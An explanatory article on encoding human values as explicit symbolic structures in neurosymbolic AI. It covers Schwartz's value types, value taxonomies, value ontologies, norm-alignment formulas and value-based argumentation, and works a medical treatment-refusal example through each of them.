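# Representing human values as explicit symbolic structures in neurosymbolic AI

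## What explicit and implicit representations of values are

An explicit value representation is a statement of the values that an artificial intelligence (AI) system serves, written as symbols with defined relations between them. It may be a graph, an ordering, a set of arguments or a logical formula. People can inspect and edit it, and a program can reason over it. The main alternative is implicit value learning, in which developers train a model on human judgments, preferences or behaviour, and values shape the model's outputs without appearing as separate parts of it. A neurosymbolic system combines neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit symbols and rules. It can keep its values in readable form while a network handles raw input such as text and images.

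Both approaches belong to value alignment, broadly the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Researchers agree on little beyond that. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers, 85 of them in full, and found that definitions varied, were often shallow and were sometimes missing. Some papers define alignment as a match between a machine's objective function and a person's, others as a relation between rules and the values those rules promote. Many treat values, goals and preferences as interchangeable. Two papers can therefore report progress on value alignment after measuring different things. Definitions are probably even looser in the wider literature, since the reviewers' screening favoured papers that attempted one. Their search ended in November 2023 and one person did all the coding, so the review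 is a better guide to how the vocabulary developed than to current usage.

### Values, norms and preferences

Most of the reviewed papers took their idea of a value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. For example, fairness is a value that applies both to sharing a cake and to sentencing a burglar, rather than to one particular act.

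A norm is a rule that requires, forbids or permits a particular kind of act, such as the rule that surgeons must obtain consent before operating. It may serve one value or several. A norm can also disappear while the value it expressed remains. McKinlay and colleagues repeat the example of duelling, once the proper answer to an insult and now a crime in many countries, though people still understand honour as a value.

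A preference is a priority between options or outcomes, as when a patient would rather recover at home than in hospital. According to McKinlay and colleagues, people apply their values to a situation to form goals, and their preferences among the options follow from those values and goals. Inferring values from preferences is much harder, because a patient who prefers to go home may value independence or family life, or may sleep badly on the ward.

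A value system is the relative importance that a person or group gives to several values, expressed as weights or an ordering. Two nurses can hold the same values and still disagree because they rank them differently. Ranking matters because a single act usually involves many values. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of churchgoing, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Schwartz (2022) adds that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them when an action would serve one cherished value and harm another.

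Schwartz sorts values into ten types by the goal that each expresses.

| Value type | Goal | Position in the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
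| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is often in contact with | Self-transcendence |
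| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

Schwartz arranges the types in a circle. Neighbouring types have similar motives, and opposite types tend to conflict. Openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. He reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. The evidence that the list is complete is weaker, and he accepts that no test could settle whether it is. Researchers in 18 countries added survey items for local values that they thought might be missing, and these items correlated with the existing types as expected. However, the researchers had assigned each item to a type beforehand, so the result is better evidence that the new items fit the scheme than that the scheme is complete.

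Moral foundations theory offers an alternative to Schwartz's list of values. Its current questionnaire measures care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. These are sources of moral judgment, so the list leaves out hedonism and achievement. Few of the papers in the review used it. McKinlay and colleagues attribute the popularity of Schwartz's theory to its empirical support and to a structure that suits machine implementation. The second reason is one of convenience, and they warn that other theories remain under-explored.

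### The treatment refusal case

A medical example illustrates these definitions. It is adapted from bioethical reasoning problems that Farjami, Redondi and Valentino wrote for their experiments with language models in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026).

A patient who is severely confused because of a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. Two values apply: one should respect others' autonomy, and promoting others' wellbeing is good. Should one give the treatment?

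Farjami and colleagues answer yes, in four steps:

1. Respect for autonomy would normally make the refusal a reason not to treat.
2. Concern for wellbeing makes the life-saving benefit a reason to treat.
3. The patient was not mentally competent when refusing, so the refusal does not express an autonomous decision.
4. The reason not to treat therefore lapses, and the reason to treat remains.

In the field's terms, the patient's lack of competence undercuts the reason not to treat, rather than outweighing it. A system that ranked wellbeing above autonomy would also recommend treatment here, but it would recommend treating a fully competent patient who refused, too. The four-step argument doesn't lead to that recommendation, because with a competent patient both reasons stand and something else has to settle the conflict.

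Autonomy is closest to self-direction and wellbeing to benevolence, and only universalism lies between those two types on Schwartz's circle, so their positions give no reason to expect a conflict. The apparent conflict comes from the few facts given in the case. The case does not specify whether the patient expressed a wish before falling ill, whether the fever will pass in time, or whether the treatment has side effects. Adding any of these details when encoding the case would change the case itself.

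### Symbols, networks and their combination

A symbolic representation uses discrete terms and explicit rules. Saker, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, give the rule square(x) → rectangle(x), which means that anything square is also a rectangle. A reader can check the rule at a glance and a program can apply it to any shape. The same notation captures part of the treatment refusal case:

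refuses(p, t) ∧ competent(p) → reason_against(t, p)

If patient p refuses treatment t and p is competent, there is a reason against giving t to p. For the feverish patient, competent(p) is false, so the rule yields no reason against treatment. Grounding links an abstract value to properties of a situation that someone can check or measure. The rule does some of this by tying autonomy to competence, which a doctor can assess.

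A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights on the connections between many simple units. Suppose developers train one on hospital notes to output a number between 0 and 1 for how confused a patient is. It might respond correctly to "not making sense since 3 a.m." although nobody wrote a rule for that phrase. But Saker and colleagues point out that a human observer cannot readily recognise what such a pattern of weights represents.

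To combine the two, a designer can have the network estimate competent(p) from the notes and then apply the rule to that estimate. In a more elaborate arrangement by Farjami and colleagues, a language model translates the premises, the explanation and the conclusion from English into logical formulas (autoformalization). A theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof, then tests whether the conclusion follows. If the proof fails, the language model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, and the cycle repeats.

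Values can become unreadable even in a neurosymbolic design. Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguish methods that compress symbolic knowledge into a network from methods that extract information from a network and reason over it as symbols. Compression discards part of the explicit meaning, so a team could start with a clear graph of values, compress it into the network's weights, and end up with a system whose values nobody can inspect when it makes a decision.

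### Learning values from human feedback

Implicit value learning has two basic steps. People compare outputs or demonstrate behaviour: an assessor reads two replies to the same question and marks the better one, or an experienced nurse performs a task while a system records it. Developers then fit a model to the data. From demonstrations they can train a model to imitate the behaviour, or infer a reward function that would explain it, which is inverse reinforcement learning. From comparisons they usually fit the reward function directly. It assigns a number r to each output, and a common formula turns the numbers into the probability that people prefer output A to output B:

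P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the two rewards are equal, output A has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and when A's reward is higher by 2, the chance is about 88 per cent. The developers fit r by adjusting it until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. They can then train a language model, or some other system, to produce outputs that receive a high reward.

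The method is appealing because people only have to choose between two replies, which is easier than describing their values directly. McKinlay and colleagues found repeated reports that people struggle to state their values outside concrete examples or to put numbers on what they want.

After training, whatever the model has learned about people's values is stored in the parameters of the reward function and the weights of the system trained on it. No single part can be identified as "fairness" by inspection. One reason is that the data record which reply an assessor preferred but not why, so a vote for the fairer reply looks the same as a vote for the shorter one. The reward function also combines every consideration into one number, and the weights that help produce fair answers also help produce grammatical ones. Researchers may later find a pattern inside a network that tracks fairness,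 but they have to search for it and then show that it affects the outputs.

In the treatment refusal case, every assessor might prefer the reply that recommends treating the feverish patient. Their choices would fit both the principle that wellbeing outranks autonomy and the principle that a refusal by an incompetent patient does not count, so they would not show which principle the assessors applied. Only comparisons that involve competent patients could distinguish the two.

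Principles written in plain English fall somewhere between explicit and implicit representations. If a developer instructs a language model to respect autonomy, anyone can read the instruction, but its terms have no defined relations that a program could reason over. What "respect" means in a given case still depends on the model's weights.

Machine ethics, the study of how to build ethical behaviour into machines, has an older distinction between top-down and bottom-up approaches. Top-down approaches derive behaviour from a theory or a set of principles. Bottom-up approaches let a system acquire ethical behaviour from examples, experience or feedback, and hybrid approaches mix the two. McKinlay and colleagues credit the distinction to a 2008 review by Wallach and Allen. It concerns where the values come from, whereas "explicit" and "implicit" describe the form they end up in. A program can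 learn readable rules from the bottom up, and principles imposed from the top down stop being readable if a team trains them into a network.

### Criteria for comparison

Explicit and implicit approaches tend to fail in different ways, so a single "alignment" score would leave out most of what matters. Six criteria cover the main differences.

| Criterion | What it asks | In the treatment refusal case |
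|---|---|---|
| Coverage of new cases | Does the system handle situations that its builders did not foresee? | The patient is concussed, not feverish |
| Consistency | Does it treat relevantly similar cases alike? | A doctor describes the same facts in other words |
| Ease of inspection | Can a person find out which values led to a decision? | Did wellbeing outweigh the refusal, or did the refusal not count? |
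| Ease of revision | Can a person change one value or rule and foresee the effects? | The hospital adopts a stricter test of competence |
| Cost of construction | How much expertise, labour, data and computing does it take? | Experts write rules, or assessors judge many cases |
| Fidelity to what people value | Does the result match what the people concerned care about? | Patients would accept its account of autonomy |

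The literature gives some support for the view that explicit representations are easier to inspect and revise while implicit ones cover more situations, but both advantages have limits. McKinlay and colleagues consider it impractical, perhaps impossible, to program every context in advance, but they also report worries that learned systems behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Coverage is therefore a problem for both kinds of representation. Sheth and colleagues argue that symbolic structures let an auditor trace a decision from input to output. They call first-order logic static and brittle, but find knowledge graphs, which store facts as labelled links between things, easy to update. They also note that users must learn formal semantics before they can give constraints to a system built on logic. A nurse who has to act on a formula may therefore be unable to read it, even if a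 logician can inspect it quickly. Both groups offer these points as assessments and did not measure them on representations of values.

Fidelity is the hardest criterion to test because it requires an independent record of what people value, and people's stated values are incomplete and their choices ambiguous. Fidelity can also conflict with consistency. If members of a group disagree about when a confused patient's refusal should count, the group has no single consistent view for a system to match.

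## Formal models of a single value and its meaning

Before a program can test whether a decision was fair, somebody has to specify which facts about a situation make a decision fair and how much each fact matters. Researchers do this in two main ways. In a value taxonomy, a graph links the abstract value to facts that a program can check. In the other approach, a value is a preference between states of the world, and a rule promotes the value if it leads to preferred states. Engineers can use the vocabulary of an ontology to express either.

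### Value taxonomies

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, define a value taxonomy as a graph with three parts:

V = (N, E, I)

N is the set of nodes, which come in two kinds. A label node contains the name of an idea, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". A property node contains a statement that a program can test, such as "this member has offered help at least as often as they have asked for it". E is the set of arrows between nodes, each running from a more general idea (the parent) to a more specific one (the child). I gives each node a number for its importance, or the symbol ⊥ if nobody has set one.

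The arrows may not form a loop, and no arrow may leave a property node. Writing N_φ for the set of property nodes, the second condition is:

there is no (n_p, n_c) ∈ E with n_p ∈ N_φ

A checkable fact always sits at the bottom of the graph, because it would be odd for a fact about requests and offers to be more general than the idea of reciprocity. A node can have several parents. For example, "equal treatment" is a more specific form of both "equality" and "social justice".

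The property nodes ground the value's meaning. Osman and d'Inverno leave the choice of language for these nodes open, so an engineer can use anything from simple true-or-false statements to deontic logic. A property can describe a result, such as an even share of work, or an act, such as telling a lie, so users of the model need not judge behaviour by results alone.

Importance runs from −1 (complete opposition to a value) through 0 (indifference) to 1 (the utmost importance). Osman and d'Inverno also require the numbers to be coherent, which means that a parent's importance must be an aggregate of its children's:

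I(n) = A{I(n′) : n′ is a child of n}

In the paper, the aggregation function A must satisfy three conditions. The order of the children doesn't affect the result, if all the children have the same importance then so does the parent, and raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's. These conditions make A a kind of average, so the parent's importance always lies within the range of its children's. The paper's examples use the ordinary mean.

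People rarely supply a number for every node, so an algorithm fills the gaps. If all of a node's children have numbers, the algorithm gives the node their mean. If a parent and all but one of its children have numbers, it gives the last child the number that makes the children's mean equal the parent's number. Sometimes that number is outside the permitted range. For example, if a parent has 0.9 and one of its two children has 0.5, the other child would need 1.3. The published algorithm has no step to catch this.

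Osman and d'Inverno assign each taxonomy to a person or group. They write V^x for x's taxonomy and V^(x>y) for what x believes y's taxonomy to be. They leave open how a group should derive its taxonomy from those of its members.

### Fairness in two communities

The running example is uHelp, a mobile app developed by a team that includes Osman, which lets people ask their social network for everyday help, such as borrowing chairs for a party. When the team discussed the app with an association of single parents in Barcelona, the parents understood fairness as balanced give and take, so members should not keep asking for help without ever offering any. A second community supported older people, who would mostly ask for help and seldom volunteer. Most of them would have been acting unfairly under the single parents' definition. This community understood fairness as an even division of work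 among the volunteers.

The resulting graph has three branches:

- fairness → reciprocity → balanced give and take → p1, p2
- fairness → fair treatment → balanced division of labour → p3
- fairness → fair treatment → fitting reward

Property p1 compares a member's requests with their offers of help. Property p2 compares the requests with the number of times other members chose that person as a helper. Property p3 holds if the volunteers have roughly equal workloads. "Fitting reward" has no property node yet, so a program cannot use it, though people can still discuss it.

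When the second community arrived, the general graph gained the nodes for fair treatment and kept all the old ones. Each community has its own importance function over the same nodes and arrows. Osman and d'Inverno write the graph for a context c as V_c = (N, E, I_c), where N is the set of nodes, E the set of arrows, and I_c the importance function. A community drops a property by setting that property's importance to zero.

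| Property | Older people's community | Single parents, after a revision |
|---|---|---|
| p1: requests in proportion to offers | 0 | 0.8 |
| p2: requests in proportion to times chosen | 0 | 0 |
| p3: even workload among volunteers | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The numbers are illustrative, and so is the revision, in which the single parents see the new branch and decide that an even workload matters to them too.

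Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge that a program needs only the bottom row of the graph to score behaviour. The upper nodes are for people, and let the two communities see that they share a concern for fairness but disagree about what it requires here. Two separate lists of rules would not show this. A third community could also use the upper nodes as a starting point.

Grounding can go wrong through simple mistakes. The paper defines p1 as the number of requests divided by the number of offers and requires the result to be greater than 1, which is the reverse of what the text describes. A member who asked for help ten times and offered it twice would pass with a ratio of 5, while one who offered ten times and asked twice would fail. Dividing offers by requests corrects the error. An advantage of an explicit representation is that a reader can find and fix a mistake like this in a minute, but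 a program would have applied the wrong rule as written.

### Scoring behaviour against a taxonomy

To measure how well the behaviour of a person, group or system e aligns with a value, Osman and d'Inverno multiply the importance of each property by the degree to which e satisfies it. They then add up the results and divide by the number of properties:

A(e, V_c) = Σ I_c(p) · sd(p, e) / |N_φ|

Here sd(p, e) is the degree of satisfaction, which someone must define for each property. For give and take, let R be the corrected ratio of offers to requests. The score is R − 1 when R is at most 1, and (R − 1) / (R_max − 1) when R is greater than 1, where R_max is a maximum chosen by the designer. If R_max is 3, a member with six offers and four requests scores 0.25, and a member with two offers and ten requests scores −0.8.

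For workload, the designer measures the distance Δ between the actual division of tasks and an even one, and sets a tolerance ε. The score is 1 − Δ/ε within the tolerance and negative outside it. Suppose three volunteers share twelve tasks, the tolerance is 0.2, and the designer uses as Δ the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A split of 5, 4 and 3 then scores about 0.89, and a split of 10, 1 and 1 about −0.37. Changing the tolerance would change both scores.

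In the paper's own example, a community satisfies p1 to degree 0.5 and p3 to degree 0.9, with importances of 1 and 0.5:

(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475

The result is hard to interpret because the formula divides by the number of properties rather than their total importance. A community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75. The example also leaves property p2 out of the count, although p2 is still in the graph with an importance of zero. Including it would lower the example's score to about 0.32, even if nobody in the community behaved differently. Neither problem affects a choice between two actions in the same context, since both actions' scores shrink by the same factor. Comparing communities would require a different divisor, such as the total importance, which gives about 0.63 here.

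### The treatment refusal case as a taxonomy

Osman and d'Inverno also worked with doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. The doctors took autonomy to require respect for the decision-making capacities of autonomous persons, and ranked it above beneficence, which covers preventing harm and providing benefits. The weights in the following taxonomy are invented for illustration, but they follow the doctors' ranking.

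The top node is "good care", with two children: respect for autonomy (importance 0.9) and concern for wellbeing (0.6). Each child has one property with the same importance as itself:

- Autonomy: nobody treats the patient against a refusal.
- Wellbeing: the patient receives the life-saving treatment.

A property scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. For the confused patient with a high fever, the two options come out as follows:

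Treat: (0.9 × 0 + 0.6 × 1) / 2 = 0.30

Withhold: (0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 0) / 2 = 0.45

The taxonomy recommends withholding the treatment. Now suppose the autonomy property says that nobody treats the patient against a *competent* refusal. The feverish patient has not made a competent refusal, so the property holds whether or not the doctors treat. Treatment then scores (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75, and the recommendation changes.

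| Patient and property | Treat | Withhold | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feverish, competence left out | 0.30 | 0.45 | Withhold |
| Feverish, competence included | 0.75 | 0.45 | Treat |
| Competent, competence included | 0.30 | 0.45 | Withhold |

When competence is included, the taxonomy gives the same answer as Farjami and colleagues and still protects a competent patient who refuses. The weights are the same in every row, so the results differ only because of one word in one property.

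The position of that word also matters. Suppose an engineer added "the patient is competent" as a third property with its own weight. The patient's competence at the time of the refusal is the same whichever option the doctors choose, so the new property would add the same amount to both scores, and the taxonomy would still recommend withholding treatment. A weighted average can represent one consideration outweighing another but not cancelling it, so the engineer has to build the cancellation into the property itself.

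Competence also comes in degrees. Let c be a doctor's estimate of it between 0 and 1, and suppose that treating a patient who refuses satisfies the autonomy property to degree 1 − c. The taxonomy recommends treatment when 0.9(1 − c) + 0.6 is greater than 0.9, which means when c is below two-thirds, the ratio of the two weights (0.6 to 0.9). Anyone who raises the weight of wellbeing therefore also raises the level of competence a patient needs for a refusal to be respected, probably without intending to.

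### Ontologies and knowledge graphs of values

A taxonomy sets out what one value means for one group, while an ontology provides a vocabulary for many values and the things connected with them. An ontology consists of classes (kinds of thing), relations between them, and axioms (statements that hold for every member of a class). A knowledge graph records particular facts in that vocabulary, and a program called a reasoner uses the axioms to derive further facts.

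*Basic Human Values and Moral Foundations Theory in ValueNet Ontology* (De Giorgis, Gangemi and Damiano, 2022) describes ValueNet, an ontology written in the standard Web Ontology Language (OWL). Its core treats a value as a frame, which describes a typical situation and the roles to fill in it. The core distinguishes between situations in which someone judges an event in light of a value, commits to a value, or recognises that a value is present. Separate modules hold particular theories of values.

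The module for Schwartz's theory contains the 19 values of his refined list and groups them into the four quadrants of his circle. Axioms link each quadrant to an attitude, either growth or self-protection, and to a focus, which indicates whether the main beneficiary is oneself or others.

| Quadrant | Attitude | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Growth | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | Growth or self-protection | Personal |
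| Conservation | Self-protection | Personal or social |
| Self-transcendence | Growth | Social |

Suppose that someone records a nurse staying after her shift to comfort a patient, and labels it as a benevolence situation. Two statements in the ontology apply:

1. Every benevolence situation is a self-transcendence situation.
2. Every self-transcendence situation has a social focus and no other focus.

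The reasoner infers that the nurse's act has a social focus, although nobody entered that fact. It uses another axiom to infer that the opposing motivation is self-enhancement.

The words "no other focus" can cause a problem if the nurse also stayed to impress her manager, because her act then belongs under self-enhancement as well. If an engineer added the plausible axiom that no focus is both personal and social, the reasoner would report a contradiction. People often act from mixed motives, so axioms that match a theory's diagram can rule out ordinary behaviour.

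ValueNet is less useful for the treatment refusal case. A reasoner could confirm that autonomy and wellbeing do not belong to opposing quadrants, but it could not determine whether the refusal is valid, because that depends on the patient's competence, a fact about the case that these classes do not represent.

Theories also define opposition differently. De Giorgis and Damiano's ontology of moral foundations theory pairs each value with its violation, such as care with harm. In Schwartz's theory, values oppose other values that people also pursue. A program that queried both modules for "the opposite of" a value would get two kinds of answer. ValueNet's knowledge graph also links word senses to moral foundations and their violations, for example "dictatorship" to oppression, so that classifiers can look for values in text.

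*An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2024) is meant to give a common language to researchers who build agents that reason about values, because they use words such as "norm" and "alignment" in incompatible ways. The ontology has 129 classes and 121 relations, and much of it comes from DOLCE, an existing general-purpose ontology. The main classes cover agents, values, norms, outcomes and statements. Alignment is represented as a statement that an agent makes about a norm or an outcome in some context, so two agents can disagree about whether a tax is fair without making the knowledge graph inconsistent.

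As a test, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues encoded three published theories, including Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy. In their version, a property node is a kind of taxonomy node, which is a kind of agent statement. A reasoner can therefore infer that every property node, such as "fairness means an even workload", is a statement of some agent's view. If-then rules keep the graph free of loops and pass importance from node to node, and the system automatically calculated alignment scores for the published examples.

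Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also checked the core ontology with a reasoner and a tool that looks for common design mistakes. These checks are good evidence that the definitions are consistent with each other. But an ontology with a perverse definition of fairness could pass both, so they provide no evidence about whether fairness requires an even workload.

### Norms that lead to preferred states

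The taxonomy scores behaviour, but engineers often need to score a rule before anyone follows it. According to *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, researchers often assume a function for how much each norm promotes each value, but rarely formalise it. The paper cites the account by Sierra, Osman and co-authors as the exception.

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, describe the world as a set of states S, a set of actions A and a set of transitions T, where a transition is a step from one state to another by means of an action. A value is a preference between states. For an agent α and a value v,

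Prf(s, s′) ∈ [−1, 1]

is positive if α prefers s′ to s with respect to v, negative if α prefers s, and zero if α is indifferent. The preference depends on properties that are relevant to the value. If the value is equality between men and women, equal pay is a relevant property, and whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000 is not.

A norm changes where actions lead. Without a tax, receiving a salary takes a person from x to x + salary. Under a norm that imposes a 20 per cent tax, the same action leads to x + 0.8 × salary. Applying a norm to the world in this way produces a new set of transitions, which Sierra and colleagues call a normative world. The norm's alignment with the value is the average preference over all the steps that people can take there:

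Algn(n, v) = (sum of Prf over every step of every path) / (total number of steps)

A path is a sequence of steps. The formula covers whole paths because a norm's long-term effects matter as well as its immediate ones, as *Value Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* explains. Large worlds have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues propose sampling them at random.

*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) illustrates the calculation with a car that can be in one of three states: Safe, Unsafe or Accident. With respect to safety, moving from Safe to Unsafe scores −0.2 and moving from Unsafe to Accident scores −0.4. Driving fast takes the car from Safe to Unsafe with probability 0.8, and from Unsafe to Accident with probability 0.6. If we add the assumption that the car otherwise stays in its current state, a norm of always driving fast allows four two-step paths from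 Safe.

| Path | Sum of preferences | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe → Safe → Safe | 0 | 0.04 |
| Safe → Safe → Unsafe | −0.2 | 0.16 |
| Safe → Unsafe → Unsafe | −0.2 | 0.32 |
| Safe → Unsafe → Accident | −0.6 | 0.48 |

The sums add up to −1.0 over eight steps, so the norm's alignment with safety is −0.125. A norm of driving slowly that keeps the car in Safe scores 0, and is therefore better aligned. Sierra and colleagues' formula treats all paths as equally likely, which flatters the fast norm, because the path that ends in an accident is also the most probable one. Weighting each path by its probability gives −0.192. (Barez and Torr report about −0.22 for a similar norm. They refer to four paths but print only one, and that path averages −0.3.)

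The zero for the slow norm points to a limitation of the formula, which measures changes between states but not how good the states are. A car that starts in Unsafe, moves to Safe and stays there scores +0.1, higher than a car that was safe throughout. In this example each preference is the difference between two levels of safety, so everything between the start and end of a path cancels out. The path Safe → Unsafe → Safe therefore scores 0, the same as never leaving Safe, although the passengers were in danger for part of the journey. Sierra and colleagues mention possible refinements, such as extra weight for important states or a penalty for fluctuating preferences, but leave them to future work.

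A numerical score lets a program search for good norms as well as assess existing ones. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra present a method for generating sets of norms that align with given values, and they calculate how much each norm contributes to the result. Such a search selects norms that score well under the definition of the value it is given, so errors in that definition become more serious.

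### Whether a definition captures the value

Sierra and colleagues' own experiment gives the clearest illustration of how much depends on the definition. Two simulated players repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they gain 6 each, and if both defect they gain 3 each. A player who defects while the other cooperates gains 9 and leaves the other with nothing. The researchers compared three norms:

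- No tax.
- A fixed tax of one-third of every gain.
- An incremental tax, which takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6, and takes 5 from a gain of 9.

They then used 20,000 sampled runs of ten rounds to measure how well each norm aligned with four definitions of equality. In the following results, the player whose values are being considered always cooperates and the other chooses at random.

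| Definition of "equality" | Ranking of the norms |
|---|---|
| The players' total gains become more equal | Incremental tax first; no tax and fixed tax tie |
| The gains become more equal, provided that mine does not fall | All three tie |
| My gain rises, provided that equality does not fall | All three tie |
| My gain rises, whatever happens to equality | No tax, then fixed tax, then incremental tax |

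The order in the first row makes sense because a fixed tax takes the same fraction from both players, leaving the relative gap between them unchanged, while the incremental tax takes proportionally more from large gains. The last row reverses the order, moving the incremental tax from first place to last. That row's definition does not involve equality, and most people would call it self-interest. Sierra and colleagues include it as one end of a range of attitudes to equality, and the formalism allows it because the mathematics does not require a preference to have any connection with the name of the value.

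Even a property that is a reasonable measure of reciprocity for most members can be a poor one for some. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that uHelp began with p2, which counts how many times others chose a member as a helper. Some members volunteered but nobody ever chose them, so the app prevented them from asking for help. Adding p1, which counts offers to help, solves that problem, but it would let members earn credit by volunteering only for jobs that someone else was sure to get.

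These models show that a value can be defined precisely enough for a program to apply the definition, and that two groups can state exactly where their definitions differ. The examples were not designed to test whether a definition matches what people mean. The players in Sierra and colleagues' experiment choose their moves at random, the satisfaction scores in the uHelp calculation are made up, and Barez and Torr acknowledge that their version still needs empirical testing. A suitable test would ask members of a community how fair each of several real cases was and compare their answers with the model's scores.

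Such a test is more important because different people build different parts of a taxonomy. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, the conference version of their work, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) note that stakeholders discuss and agree on the abstract ideas while engineers define the properties. They suggest that AI could eventually help build taxonomies by learning from people's interactions, though they expect this learning to introduce its own errors. Until then, a single parent who agrees to "balanced give and take" may never see the ratio an engineer chose to represent it, and the app could refuse her next request because of that ratio alone.

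## Formal models of choosing when values conflict

The taxonomy for the treatment refusal case settled a conflict between two values by adding weighted scores. Another tradition in AI treats the decision as a debate, in which each consideration is an argument and a program works out which arguments survive the objections to them. This suits the refusal case because an objection can either outweigh an argument or undercut it.

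### Arguments and attacks

Most of this work builds on a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. An argumentation framework, in his sense, has two parts:

AF = (AR, attacks)

AR is a set of arguments, and "attacks" is a list of pairs (x, y) in which x is an objection to y. The theory ignores the contents of an argument, so it can be a formal proof or a remark at a bedside. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Chorley, in *Persuasion and Value in Legal Argument*, set out Dung's conditions for accepting a set S of arguments together:

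- S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks another argument in S.
- S defends an argument if some member of S attacks each of that argument's attackers.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is a preferred extension if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.

An argument can also defend itself by attacking its attacker. A credulous reasoner accepts any argument that belongs to at least one preferred extension, while a sceptical reasoner accepts only arguments that belong to every one.

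The treatment refusal case starts with two arguments:

- R: withhold the treatment, because the patient has refused it.
- L: give the treatment, because it will save the patient's life.

The doctors cannot do both, so R and L attack each other. This produces two preferred extensions, {R} and {L}. A credulous reasoner can accept either argument, a sceptical reasoner accepts neither, and the theory gives no reason to choose between R and L.

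### Values and audiences

Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), supplied a reason by attaching values to arguments. In value-based argumentation, a framework has five parts:

VAF = (AR, attacks, V, val, P)

V is a set of values, and val(x) is the value that argument x promotes. P is the set of possible audiences, where an audience is a ranking of the values, together with whoever holds it. The central rule separates an attack from a successful attack, or defeat:

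x defeats y for audience a if x attacks y and a does not rank val(y) above val(x)

An attack fails only when the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. It still succeeds if the two arguments promote the same value, or if the audience has no ranking for the two values. The program then applies Dung's definitions to the successful attacks only.

Suppose that R promotes autonomy and L promotes wellbeing. If an audience ranks autonomy first, L's attack on R fails and R's attack on L succeeds, so the audience accepts R. An audience that ranks wellbeing first accepts L. The two audiences can agree about every fact and still disagree about the decision. Bench-Capon and his co-authors compare this to a dispute over income tax, in which one side wants higher rates to promote equality and the other wants lower rates to promote enterprise. Both arguments are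 valid.

The feverish patient brings in a third argument:

- C: the patient was not competent when refusing, so the refusal is not an autonomous decision.

C attacks R. C concerns what respect for autonomy requires, so it seems natural to give it the value of autonomy. C and R then share a value, so C's attack succeeds for every audience. R still defeats L for the audience that ranks autonomy first, but C defeats R and so defends L.

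| Audience | R and L only | With C added |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy above wellbeing | {R}: withhold | {C, L}: treat |
| Wellbeing above autonomy | {L}: treat | {C, L}: treat |
| No ranking | {R} or {L} | {C, L}: treat |

An argument is objectively acceptable if it is accepted under every full ranking of the values, subjectively acceptable if it is accepted under only some, and indefensible if it is accepted under none. C changes L from subjectively to objectively acceptable and makes R indefensible. If the patient is competent, C is false, and the outcome again depends on the ranking. The framework gives the same answer as the four-step argument of Farjami and colleagues, and for the same reason.

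The result depends on which value an engineer assigns to C. If C promotes wellbeing, its attack on R fails for the audience that ranks autonomy first, and that audience accepts both C and R. It would then believe that the refusal was not autonomous, yet withhold treatment out of respect for autonomy. The formal definitions allow this, although it makes little sense. An objection to a premise should probably succeed for every audience. To guarantee that, an engineer can give such objections the value of the argument they attack, or a separate value, such as accuracy, that every audience must rank first.

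Values can also produce an answer where Dung's theory accepts nothing. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, describe three arguments in a ring, each attacking the next. One promotes life and two promote property. Without values, the only preferred extension is empty. With values, audiences that rank life first and audiences that rank property first both accept the life argument. If life ranks first, the audience ignores the attack on the life argument. If property ranks first, that attack would succeed, but the attacker is defeated by the other property argument, which the life argument can no longer defeat.

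### Finding and disputing a ranking

People rarely enter a dispute with their values already ranked. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, follow the philosopher John Searle in holding that people typically form a ranking by reasoning about what to do. One of their algorithms therefore takes a set of arguments that somebody wants to accept and looks for a ranking under which exactly those arguments are accepted.

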